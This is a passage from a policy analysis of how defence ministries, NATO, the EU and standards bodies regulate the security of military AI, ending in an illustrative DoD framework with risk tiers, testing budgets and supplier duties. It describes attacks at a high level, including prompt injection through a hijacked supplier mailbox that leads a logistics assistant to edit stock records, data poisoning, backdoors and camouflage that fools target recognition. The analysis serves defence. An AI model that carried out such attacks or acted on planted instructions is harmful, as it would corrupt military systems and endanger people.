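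This makes it clear who is accountable, but the organisations are largely reporting on themselves. The 2025 report drew on their statements when it concluded that governance matched the amount of AI in use. It also described the work as "at a formative stage" and found that a shortage of qualified staff was the biggest challenge. The directive allows for this by letting teams that cannot yet comply plan how they will. Its detailed guidance is not public, but the ministry's Defence AI Centre has published a practitioner's handbook. The law firm Burges Salmon considers the handbook an important indication of how the ministry expects suppliers to design AI and prove it is dependable.

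### NATO's principles and unfinished certification

NATO can set rules for its own staff and systems, but each member decides what its national forces must do. The principles NATO adopted in 2021 call for testing the safety, security and robustness of AI throughout its life, including through NATO or national certification, but do not name particular attacks.

NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard in February 2023. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of that year as the target, but in November 2024 JSP 936 described the standard as still in development. According to NATO, it will be a process standard, and the board's tools will be available to members who want them. A process standard covers how a team works, for example whether it tested a detector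 against altered images and recorded the results, so a detector could pass even if a painted roof fooled it.

NATO revised its AI strategy in 2024. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that the revision made the strategy's brief suggestions about testing much more detailed. The revised strategy calls for "key elements" of an alliance-wide system for testing and evaluating AI. Shared test sites would be most useful to smaller members that can't afford their own red teams.

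### The European Union's military exclusion

The EU's AI Act is binding law with regulators to enforce it, but it leaves out most military AI. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as organisations sell or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the system's purpose rather than the type of organisation, so a private company that builds a targeting tool only for armies is exempt, but a defence ministry that offered its translation software to civilian courts would not be.

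Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* justifies the exclusion on the grounds that the EU's treaties leave national security to member states and that public international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. However, international law mainly governs when and how states may use force. It does not specify how a supplier should guard model weights or test an assistant for prompt injection, so national defence ministries have to write those rules.

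The word "exclusively" matters most for dual-use products, which have both military and civilian uses. Under Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, a company that sells the same drone detector to armies and civilian police must make it comply with the act, although an army's use of it remains exempt. If an army lends a purely military system to a civilian relief agency, the agency must ensure that the system complies.

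The exclusion covers AI systems, but the act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. A developer that sells such a model to European businesses still has those duties if it also sells the model to an army. Developers of the most capable models must protect them against cyber attacks, so a military customer may benefit from the act even though it does not cover the customer's own use. The act would probably not require this protection for a version trained for one army and supplied only to that army.

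Article 15 requires high-risk civilian systems to have suitable defences against data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. The duties for one main group of high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a page from Modulos, which sells compliance software.

The act excludes national security but not public security, and an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog warns that the two are hard to separate. When soldiers help police guard a railway station, their use of a face-recognition model could count as either.

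### China and India

China's public rules on AI security mainly concern civilian services. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover an assistant that only the armed forces use. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024, names data poisoning, adversarial attacks and model theft, but it is only guidance.

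China's 2021 position paper on military AI, submitted to a United Nations arms control conference, called for secure AI data and for weapons that people can suspend at any time. The paper does not set rules for the Chinese military. The military may have stricter rules that it keeps secret, so the lack of public rules is only weak evidence that its systems are insecure.

In October 2024, India launched a framework and guidelines for evaluating trustworthy AI in its armed forces. The framework's five principles include reliability and robustness, and safety and security.

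### Political declarations

The best-known international statement is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. It calls on states to give military AI well-defined uses, to test its safety, security and effectiveness rigorously throughout its life, and to implement safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Deactivation is useful for security because it works whether a programming error or a planted backdoor caused the behaviour, provided someone notices it.

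The declaration has no legal force. It does not name any AI-specific attacks, set minimum test results or provide for inspectors. Nor does it create a channel for one state to warn another about a flaw in a model they both use. Officials can cite it as a public commitment when they ask for a testing budget, but an engineer could not use it to decide whether a system is secure.

### Technical standards a defence regulator could adopt

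The most complete of the technical standards is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). It began as a voluntary code of practice that the UK government published in January 2025. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, ETSI built on this code and on earlier British and American guidelines. ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. It remains voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

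The standard's 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. It names data poisoning, indirect prompt injection and attacks that reveal training data, and does not exclude military systems. Developers and operators must give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and must assess the risk of those permissions. For the air base with the logistics assistant, a contract based on the standard could therefore require the supplier to justify the assistant's ability to edit stock records. Operators must also repeat evaluations of any released model they intend to use, so the base could not rely entirely on the developer's own scores.

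Other requirements are too vague to enforce as written. The ETSI standard requires designs that "withstand adversarial AI attacks" but sets no maximum success rate for those attacks. No current language model resists every prompt injection, so a buyer and supplier would have to agree on a limit. The standard recommends but does not require independent security testers, and it lets operators consider cost and their own risk tolerance when choosing controls.

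NIST's Cyber AI Profile is at an earlier stage. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft published on 16 December 2025, adapts NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and resisting attacks that use AI. One outcome in that framework is an up-to-date inventory of software, services and systems. For the logistics assistant, this would mean listing the model, the mail software and the database connector. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) reported more than 1,400 comments on the draft, and NIST held working sessions on it in spring 2026. The project's web page now calls the profile the Cyber SI Profile, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents.

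NIST's control overlays would fit more easily into DoD's authorisation process. An overlay adapts an existing catalogue of security controls to one kind of system, and US assessors already know the catalogue. In January, NIST (2026) released an outline for predictive AI, such as models that forecast equipment failures. One control would apply least privilege to users, services, models and data pipelines.

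NIST planned to publish the first full drafts by June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page last updated on 20 October, lists nothing newer than the January outline. The outline assumes that a security failure would do "moderate" harm, the middle of three US government levels. That may suit a model that forecasts maintenance, but a defence regulator would have to add stronger controls for one that helps select targets. NIST has said it will reconsider the assumption.

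| Instrument | Whom it binds | Does it cover military AI? | Does it name AI-specific attacks? | Who checks compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 | UK defence staff, and suppliers through contracts | Yes | Yes, but not prompt injection | Mainly the defence organisations themselves |
| NATO's principles | Members, by political commitment | Yes | No | NATO or national certifiers |
| EU AI Act | Companies and public bodies | Not if the purpose is exclusively military | Yes | National regulators and the European Commission |
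| China's generative AI measures | Providers of services to the public | Not purely internal use | No | Chinese regulators |
| Political Declaration | Nobody legally | Yes | No | Nobody |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | It can | Yes | Whoever the law or contract names |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile (draft) | Nobody | It can | Yes | Nobody |
| NIST's control overlays (outline) | Nobody yet | They can | Yes, by linking controls to NIST's list of attacks | The system's usual security assessors |

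No instrument in the table combines binding military rules, a full list of attacks and independent checks. A defence ministry could fill part of the gap by writing ETSI's standard into its contracts, because the standard is finished and lists the attacks that JSP 936 leaves out.

### Systems that allies share

Suppose British and American forces use the same logistics assistant at a joint base, and its German supplier also sells a civilian version. DoD needs an authorisation to operate before it can use the assistant. The UK Ministry of Defence requires its responsible officer to be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy. The supplier may have duties under the AI Act for the civilian version. If an urgent fix takes five days to review in one country and 60 in the other, the two forces will run different versions for 55 days, and an attacker can keep targeting the older one.

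Allies may word similar requirements differently. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the wording of three policies on human control of weapons. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", Britain "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A supplier might satisfy all three with one design but still have to write a separate justification for each.

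Allies could avoid some of this work by accepting each other's test results, but detailed results are often secret. A report on a radar detector might reveal where to place reflectors to hide a vehicle. It could also expose attack methods that the testing country wants to use against its enemies. JSP 936 recommends finding other ways to gain sufficient understanding when full disclosure is impossible, but doesn't specify any.

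Allies could share a summary that leaves out the successful attacks. It could give the type of attack, the number of attempts, the testers' access, and the system's version and settings. As in the earlier example, 300 failed attempts at prompt injection would rule out a success rate above about 1%. If a second ally also made 300 attempts without success, the combined limit would fall to about 0.5%, but not if both had used the same emails. The summary therefore has to describe the attacks in enough detail to show any overlap.

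An ally could also run its own secret tests and report only the outcome. This protects the ally's testing methods, but the system's owner may be unwilling to hand over the model. A joint team with security clearances from both countries could test the system at the owner's site, which is practical for a few close allies but difficult for a large alliance.

A common NATO standard would reduce the number of agreements needed, since separate agreements between every pair of its 32 members would total 496. With a process standard, a country can prove that it followed an agreed procedure without disclosing what the tests found. But the officer who accepts the remaining risk of using the assistant would still need to know whether the testers had tried to make it alter stock records, and whether it had the same database permissions during the tests as it does at the joint base.

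## What would a regulatory framework need to contain?

A defence ministry that regulates AI security has to decide which systems to cover, what evidence to require for each, who checks it and what happens when a system fails. The framework here is illustrative and built around US institutions. No government has adopted it, and its tiers, time limits and thresholds are invented.

### Scope and a register

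The framework should cover every AI system that DoD uses in its work, including free trials, open-source tools and office assistants. Britain exempts office tools that write harmless text, but such an exemption can let through an assistant that can read and send restricted files. Research prototypes could stay outside the framework until someone connects them to live data or a real operation.

The rules would apply to what DoD buys and uses, not to other AI development. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* notes that Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, rejects the idea that security requires a licensing regime for AI development. Requiring a licence to train models would contradict that policy, but setting conditions on DoD's own purchases would not.

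DoD cannot fix or withdraw a flawed model if it does not know which units are running it. A register would solve this by listing each system's model version, host, suppliers, data, tools and missions, the officer responsible for it, and the date its approval expires. Administrators could compare the register with network scans to find undeclared systems. A complete register would also help an enemy choose targets, so DoD should keep the most sensitive entries on a classified network.

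### Three tiers of risk

DoD has too few testers to examine every system closely. Tiers direct their time to the systems that could do the most damage.

An assessor would first rate the worst plausible harm as limited, serious or severe, which puts the system in Tier 1, 2 or 3. A system in Tier 1 or 2 then moves up a tier if outsiders can supply its inputs and it can act on them without a person's approval. The air base's logistics assistant could do serious harm, so it starts in Tier 2. It moves to Tier 3 because it reads suppliers' email and can edit stock records without approval. If a clerk had to approve every change and every outgoing message, the assistant would stay in Tier 2, which gives the base a reason to accept those limits.

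Multiplying scores for harm, exposure and power to act would be simpler but dangerous. A target-recognition aid only gives advice, so it would score zero for power to act. Its overall score would then be zero too, even though its advice could get people killed.

As with the Army's layers, someone outside the programme should choose the tier, and the people who do this will need training. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) found that only 267 acquisition staff had completed DoD's introductory course on CMMC by September 2025, while about 113,000 would need to complete it to meet the CMMC office's goal.

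| | Tier 1: limited harm | Tier 2: serious harm | Tier 3: severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible result | Wasted time or an embarrassing error | A disrupted operation or a leak of restricted data | Deaths or the failure of a major mission |
| Minimum controls | Approved hosting, secure login, activity logs | Tier 1 controls, least privilege, a list of components, human approval of irreversible actions | Tier 2 controls, strong protection of weights, a rehearsed fallback, constant monitoring |
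| Evidence before use | Supplier's test results and a standard automated test | Attacks on the whole system by a team outside the programme | Attacks in realistic conditions by independent testers who know the design and can adapt |
| Who accepts the risk | Local authorising official | Authorising official and the officer in charge of the mission | A senior commander and the service's authorising official |
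| Check after a change | Automated | Automated, with human testers for new tools or data | Human testers before the change takes effect |
| Longest waiver | 180 days | 90 days | 30 days |

### Two systems in the framework

A drafting assistant that runs on DoD's servers and has no tools, web search or access to files belongs in Tier 1. Its only input is what a user types or pastes. A pasted document might contain hidden instructions, but because the assistant cannot act, the worst they could do is spoil a draft that the user then reads.

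A target-recognition aid that marks possible military vehicles in drone video belongs in Tier 3, even if an analyst confirms every target. The enemy controls much of what the camera sees, and a wrong label could lead to deaths.

| | Drafting assistant | Target-recognition aid |
|---|---|---|
| What it must prove | Other users and the supplier cannot read what someone types, and the logs work | Its error rates in the expected terrain and weather; its resistance to decoys, nets and printed patterns; the origin of its data and weights; analysts' ability to catch its mistakes at a realistic pace |
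| Who signs | The authorising official for the service that hosts it | The commander responsible for the strikes and the service's authorising official, after reading the independent testers' report |
| What suspends its use | A leak of users' text, an unannounced change of model, or the addition of any tool | A marking that repeatedly hides vehicles, an unexplained fall in accuracy, an altered model file, a protected building labelled as a target, or the loss of a drone carrying the model |

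Testing the aid would be expensive. By the earlier rule for tests without a failure, it would take about 3,000 independent trials without an error to support a claim that the aid labels fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as military. Thousands of frames of the same bus would not count as independent trials. Most trials would have to use recorded or simulated images, with a smaller number in the field to check that the simulation matches reality.

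When the aid is suspended, analysts go back to searching the video themselves. This works only if the unit has kept enough trained analysts, which is why Tier 3 requires a rehearsed fallback.

### CMMC's record

CMMC is the closest American precedent, and its history suggests that a new scheme would take years. DoD's inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors were not consistently applying the security controls their contracts required. DoD launched CMMC in 2020 and simplified it in 2021 after complaints about its cost and complexity. It completed the main rule in October 2024 and began putting requirements into contracts in November 2025. DoD then suspended the main phase of outside assessments four months before that phase was due to start.

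The delay is more striking because, as DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2* explains, CMMC only made companies prove that they had security controls that were already required. An AI framework would have to write new requirements as well as check that companies meet them.

CMMC sets its levels by the sensitivity of the data a company handles. Level 1 has 15 requirements, Level 2 has 110 and Level 3 adds another 24. Setting levels by data sensitivity works for protecting documents but would be a poor guide to the risk of many AI systems. A company could train a detector on public photographs, which need little protection, and sell it for use in choosing targets.

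The number of assessments also fell far short of the need. Companies had earned 1,074 Level 2 certificates by the end of March 2026, according to Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a log kept by a seller of compliance software. By mid-August the total was about 2,000, according to The Cyber AB (2026), which accredits CMMC's assessors. That was an increase of roughly 200 a month. DoD said that more than 100,000 companies needed outside assessments, which would take about 40 years at that rate. Because a certificate lasts three years, keeping all those companies certified would require about 2,800 assessments a month.

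This probably understates what assessors could have done, since many companies had no reason to hurry before the requirement took effect. The number of certified assessors rose from 633 in December 2025 to more than 1,100 in August 2026. The Cyber AB, which has an interest in the scheme's survival, argues that there would have been enough assessors by the end of 2028.

### Fixed controls or required outcomes

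A fixed control is a specific measure, such as a physical login card, while a required outcome is a result, such as an attack success rate below 1%.

The case for fixed controls is that companies know what to install and assessors can easily check whether they have installed it. Some controls are also clearly worth having. The Cyber AB said multifactor login was the most useful one in its experience, and also praised access limits, monitored logs and prompt patching.

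The case for regulating outcomes is that a company can have every required control and still be easy to attack. Davies, DoD's chief information officer, said that "compliance doesn't equal security" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Even The Cyber AB complained that most of the required paperwork added cost without a matching reduction in risk. Fixed lists of controls also become outdated. CMMC still uses a NIST standard from 2020, although NIST replaced it in May 2024, and GAO reports that updating the training and exams could take up to a year after new rules are final. According to Cummings, universities also want more flexible requirements, though the change would save them money too.

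Outcomes are hard to define for AI because the result depends on the attacker, as the two versions of the attack tool Shade showed. If a contract set a 5% limit on successful attacks without describing the attacker, the supplier could pass by testing against a weak one.

Fixed controls are better for permissions, hosting and logs because they protect a system whoever attacks it. For the model's behaviour, it is better to require specific outcomes, provided the rules also set the testers' skill, access and time. DoD could put the lasting duties in regulation and the list of tests in a technical annex that it revises twice a year. It would have to state in each contract which edition of the annex applies, so that the supplier does not face new tests without notice.

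### Certifying the supplier, the model or the whole system

Inspecting the supplier protects things the customer never sees, such as the original weights and training data, and one inspection can cover many products. Large contractors already find supplier-level checks useful. Secureframe reports that Lockheed Martin lets suppliers with CMMC Level 2 status, including those that assessed themselves, skip an additional risk survey.

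Testing the model avoids repeating work for every system built on it. But it leaves out connections, such as the logistics assistant's links to its mailbox and database, which only a test of the whole system covers. The objection to testing whole systems is the cost of doing it at every base.

DoD can reduce repeated testing by approving configurations. Suppose 300 bases use an AI logistics assistant in five different configurations. DoD would inspect the supplier once, test each model version once and test each of the five configurations. Each base would only have to show that its settings match an approved configuration. A base that added a tool would lose its approval until someone tested the new combination.

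Approvals for suppliers and models should last for different lengths of time. Inspecting a supplier every three years may be enough if it confirms each year that nothing important has changed. A model's approval should end when its weights change, because a three-year certificate would span 18 releases if a developer released a model every two months.

A system also needs a new check when its data or tools change, even if the model stays the same. After passing its own assessment, The Cyber AB found that new software or cloud services could unintentionally change what the assessment had covered. For AI, the assessor should reconsider the tier before anyone connects a new tool. A new source of training data requires new accuracy tests and a check of the data's origin, while a routine update to an input filter may need only an automated test.

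### What suppliers owe and what it costs them

DoD cannot see thefts from a supplier's network or changes the supplier makes to a model before delivery. Suppliers should therefore have to protect model weights, list their components, give notice before changing a model, report incidents and keep the records investigators would need. When a product includes free software such as LiteLLM, the contractor that added it should take on these duties.

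WilmerHale's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements and Launches Review of Cybersecurity Certification* (2026) explains that a standard contract clause already requires companies to report cyber incidents, preserve copies of affected systems, give DoD access and pass these duties on to certain subcontractors. An AI clause could extend these duties to cover the model's version, its inputs and the actions it took.

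Small suppliers matter because attackers can use them to reach larger targets. In August 2026, IEH, which makes connectors used in Patriot missiles, disclosed that a phishing attack had compromised an employee's mailbox. Secureframe reports that IEH found no evidence of stolen data. The hypothetical attack on the logistics assistant also begins with a hijacked supplier mailbox.

The cost to these companies is disputed. The SBA (2026), the federal agency for small businesses, estimated that a small company's total cost could reach about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment. If DoD abolished outside assessments, companies would still pay about two-thirds of the higher figure, because they would still have to install and document the controls. DoD's estimates covered only the assessments and ranged from $4,042 to $117,768.

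DefenseScoop reported another estimate of more than $7 billion a year for small and medium-sized businesses. Across 100,000 companies, that is about $70,000 each, or $210,000 over a certificate's three years, so the SBA's figures may be for an expensive case rather than a typical one. The SBA was also campaigning for the pause. The Cyber AB replied that about 80% of authorised assessment firms are small businesses that meet the same standard themselves, but these firms specialise in security, so their experience is weak evidence about a machine shop's.

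Even the lower costs would be too high for the company that wrote the logistics assistant's connector if its contract is worth only a few thousand dollars. DoD or the main contractor could instead run the connector on its own servers and test it there. The company would have to supply its code and report known flaws, but would not need its own secure network.

Subsidies have so far been small compared with the number of suppliers. A Senate proposal described by Secureframe would give small businesses up to $100,000 each for CMMC assessments, but its $50 million total would fund only 500 grants of that size. About 1,600 organisations were using the NSA's free security services in August 2025, while some 200,000 companies supply DoD. *AI and Cybersecurity in the Defense Industrial Base* (2026) proposes shared or subsidised AI defences for small suppliers. The paper is based on a presentation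 by the security chief of the contractor Leidos and was published by the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group whose members would benefit from such support. Even so, a small company can't defend itself alone against attackers with advanced models.

Clearer contracts would cost less than any of this. Industry groups told DoD during its review that unclear labelling of restricted information leads large contractors to impose full CMMC requirements on companies that may never handle such information. A contract for an AI system should state the system's tier and exactly which data, code or access each subcontractor will receive.

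### Self-attestation or inspection

When a company attests to its own security, DoD gets a quick answer and the company avoids paying an assessor. Officials also argue that inspections drive away businesses DoD needs. Michael Duffey, DoD's under secretary for acquisition, said in the War Department (2026) announcement of the pause that industry could not keep pace while "drowning in peacetime paperwork".

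CMMC's history favours outside inspection over self-attestation where failure would be serious. Self-attestation was in place when the inspector general found widespread inconsistency in 2019. The Cyber AB admits that its own self-assessment was less rigorous than the outside assessment that followed, because security staff are reluctant to report problems that their managers may see as poor performance. This admission supports the service that The Cyber AB oversees, but staff in most organisations have the same incentive not to report problems.

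Tier 1 could rely on self-attestation with occasional inspections, while Tiers 2 and 3 would need outside testers. CMMC's assessors check a company's controls but do not attack its models, so they could not readily fill this role.

Suppose DoD has 100 Tier 3 systems and updates each four times a year. If a full test takes four experts three weeks, testing every update would require 4,800 person-weeks, or about 110 testers working 44 weeks a year. If three of each system's four updates are minor and need only two person-weeks each, about 41 testers would be enough. A team of that size is manageable, but the estimate holds only if somebody reliable decides which updates are minor.

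DoD should choose and pay the Tier 3 testers. Under CMMC, a company hires the firm that assesses it for Level 2, so a strict assessor may lose business to a lenient one. Government assessors conduct Level 3 assessments. A similar arrangement would suit AI systems whose designs are too secret to show to many outside firms.

Testers also need steady demand. Assessment firms spent years preparing for CMMC, but DoD suspended the requirement without first telling The Cyber AB, the accreditation body. The Cyber AB warns that these firms could not survive another long delay. Policy may change again, because Davies had a confirmation hearing in December to become national cyber director, according to DiMolfetta and colleagues. A multi-year contract would protect a core team of testers from some of these changes.

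### Enforcement and false claims

Some suppliers and units will find it cheaper to ignore the rules, so the framework needs a way to enforce them. DoD could set a deadline for correcting a minor breach, and respond to a dangerous one by reducing the system's permissions, suspending it or refusing the supplier new contracts. Contract penalties do not affect DoD's own commanders, so the authorising official must be able to withdraw permission when a base connects an untested tool.

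Contractors also face the False Claims Act, which makes companies liable for knowingly making false claims for government payment. In June 2026 LOGZONE, an Alabama company, agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in two Navy contracts. The settlement does not prove the allegations. However, Secureframe reports that government assessors gave the company a score of minus 170 on a scale from minus 203 to 110, which shows that inspections can reveal large shortfalls.

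In *AI Supply Chain and Security*, the law firm Freshfields expects AI requirements to become a prime target for such cases. The firm advises companies on these risks, so it gains when they worry about them, but the concern is reasonable. A supplier that certifies its model as "secure against prompt injection" may be wrong within a week if someone invents a new attack. DoD should ask suppliers to certify facts they can know, such as which model they delivered, which tests they ran and what the results were.

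The Internet Security Alliance suggests a safe harbour, which would limit liability for companies that can demonstrate good controls. This could encourage companies to look for flaws and report them, but it could also protect companies that document controls and mostly don't apply them. A narrower version would cover only suppliers that had completed the required tests and promptly disclosed any serious weakness they found.

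Penalties deter cheating only if DoD inspects often enough. A company gains financially from cheating when

c > q × F,

where c is the money it saves, q the chance that an inspector catches it and F the cost of being caught. If a company saves $100,000 by skipping controls and would pay a penalty the size of LOGZONE's, the chance of being caught has to be about 20% to remove the gain. If it would also lose $5 million in contracts, about 2% is enough. For 100,000 companies, that would mean some 2,000 random inspections a year if each inspection found any cheating, which is within the recent capacity of CMMC's assessors. The calculation does not help with companies that are careless or mistaken, because they do not expect to be caught at all.

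### Speed, assurance and waivers

Waiting for a safer system can cost lives if the current method is worse. Suppose analysts miss ten enemy vehicles in every 100. With the target-recognition aid they miss six, but if the enemy uses camouflage that defeats the aid, they trust it too much and miss 30. If the enemy has such camouflage on a share p of its vehicles, the average number missed is

6(1 − p) + 30p.

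This is less than ten if p is below one-sixth. A commander who expects the camouflage to be rare should field the aid now, even though an attack on it can succeed.

The argument for assurance is that p can rise quickly. An enemy that discovers a working pattern can paint it on every vehicle, which may defeat the aid in every unit at once. Human analysts also make mistakes, but they are less likely to all make the same one. Intelligence officers would have to estimate how soon the enemy could find such a pattern. The calculation also leaves out civilians whom the aid labels as targets, and they need a separate limit.

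DoD can field a system somewhat faster without giving up the tests if it does so in stages. A unit could first run the aid on recorded video, then alongside analysts who see its answers only after reaching their own. Commanders would learn how it performs in the field before anyone depended on it.

Urgent operations will sometimes require a waiver. It should state which requirement is being waived, what extra precautions apply and which official accepts the risk, and it should expire on a fixed date unless a more senior official renews it. No waiver should remove the activity logs or the ability to switch the system off, because both matter most when a system is untested.

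CMMC offers a precedent for time limits on fixing security gaps. According to the DoD CIO, companies that pass a Level 2 self-assessment with certain gaps have 180 days to close them. Prompt injection has no patch, so the unit would have to close that gap by removing the AI system's access to data or tools.

Waivers can also hide a lack of testers. In January 2025 DoD let senior acquisition officials waive CMMC assessments, and CMMC's managers told GAO that waivers would help them cope with problems outside their control. GAO replied that waivers would not solve those problems and could undermine the scheme if used often. DoD should therefore publish the number of waivers where it safely can. If more than one in ten Tier 3 systems needed a waiver, DoD would have to hire more testers or change a requirement that nobody can meet.

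### Public or secret standards

Public standards let suppliers design for the requirements before they bid, and let outside experts point out mistakes. They also make it easier for allies to accept the results. CMMC is based on a public NIST standard, and The Cyber AB says people and companies from 30 countries take part in the scheme.

The case for keeping the tests themselves secret is stronger. A developer that knows which hostile emails a test uses can train its model to resist those emails and little else. An enemy that learns the pass mark for a target-recognition aid also learns how many mistakes commanders will tolerate.

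DoD could publish the duties, the tiers and the general test methods, while keeping the test cases and detailed results secret. Testers would have to replace the cases regularly, because every test of an online model reveals the cases used to the model's operator. Suppliers that fail should learn enough to correct the fault, and full details should go to staff with the right clearance.

### Measuring whether it works

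Certificates and completed forms measure activity rather than outcomes. The Internet Security Alliance says that CMMC never had a measure of outcomes and that any AI scheme should have one from the start. But GAO reports that DoD acted on its 2021 recommendation to develop outcome-based measures for CMMC. Both could be right if DoD defined the measures but has too few results to show whether certification makes companies safer.

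For AI, DoD could track how often testers' attacks succeed each year, with the testers' skill, time and access held constant. It could also track how long suppliers take to correct serious flaws and how often an incident recurs after a supposed fix. The testers would need to use current attacks, because otherwise a better result might show only that models resist old ones.

Random inspections would also help DoD learn whether inspection improves security. DoD could compare later breaches at randomly inspected companies with those at similar companies it did not inspect. If inspection cut the share of companies with a serious breach from 10% to 5%, DoD would need about 430 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would have to search both groups equally hard for breaches, because inspected companies may become better at noticing them.

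### What existing law supports

Much of the framework could build on existing US law and policy. ARI, an advocacy group that helped keep section 1533 in the fiscal 2026 act, says the section calls for assessment levels based on each use's risk and a process for approving uses. Freshfields quotes section 1513 as covering data poisoning, tampering and theft, as well as continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

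| Part of the framework | Existing support | What DoD would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and register | Section 1512 calls for a department-wide policy covering a system's whole life | A record of each system's version, tools and owner |
| Risk tiers | Section 1533 bases assessment on risk, and section 1513 requires proportionate security | The definitions of the tiers |
| Controls and evidence | Section 1512 calls for testing standards, and systems already need an authorisation to operate | Minimum tests for each tier |
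| Checks after a change | Sections 1512 and 1513 call for monitoring | A list of changes that require new tests |
| Supplier duties | Section 1513 and the existing clause on cyber incidents | Standard terms on weights, model changes and AI records |
| Independent assessors | CMMC's assessors and DoD's own assessment centre | Testers who can attack AI systems |
| Enforcement | Contract remedies, the False Claims Act and the power to withdraw an authorisation | Penalties tied to specific AI duties |
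| Waivers | The June 2026 presidential memorandum allows waivers of its policies for up to a year | Shorter limits for security requirements |
| Measures of success | Section 1512 requires a report on gaps in security | Regular results from comparable tests |

DoD could start with the register and the tiers, which it can apply to its own systems without waiting for new contract terms. Supplier duties will take longer, because DoD has to write them into its contracting rules and then into individual contracts. The shortage of AI testers may take longest to solve, and Tier 3 depends most on those testers.
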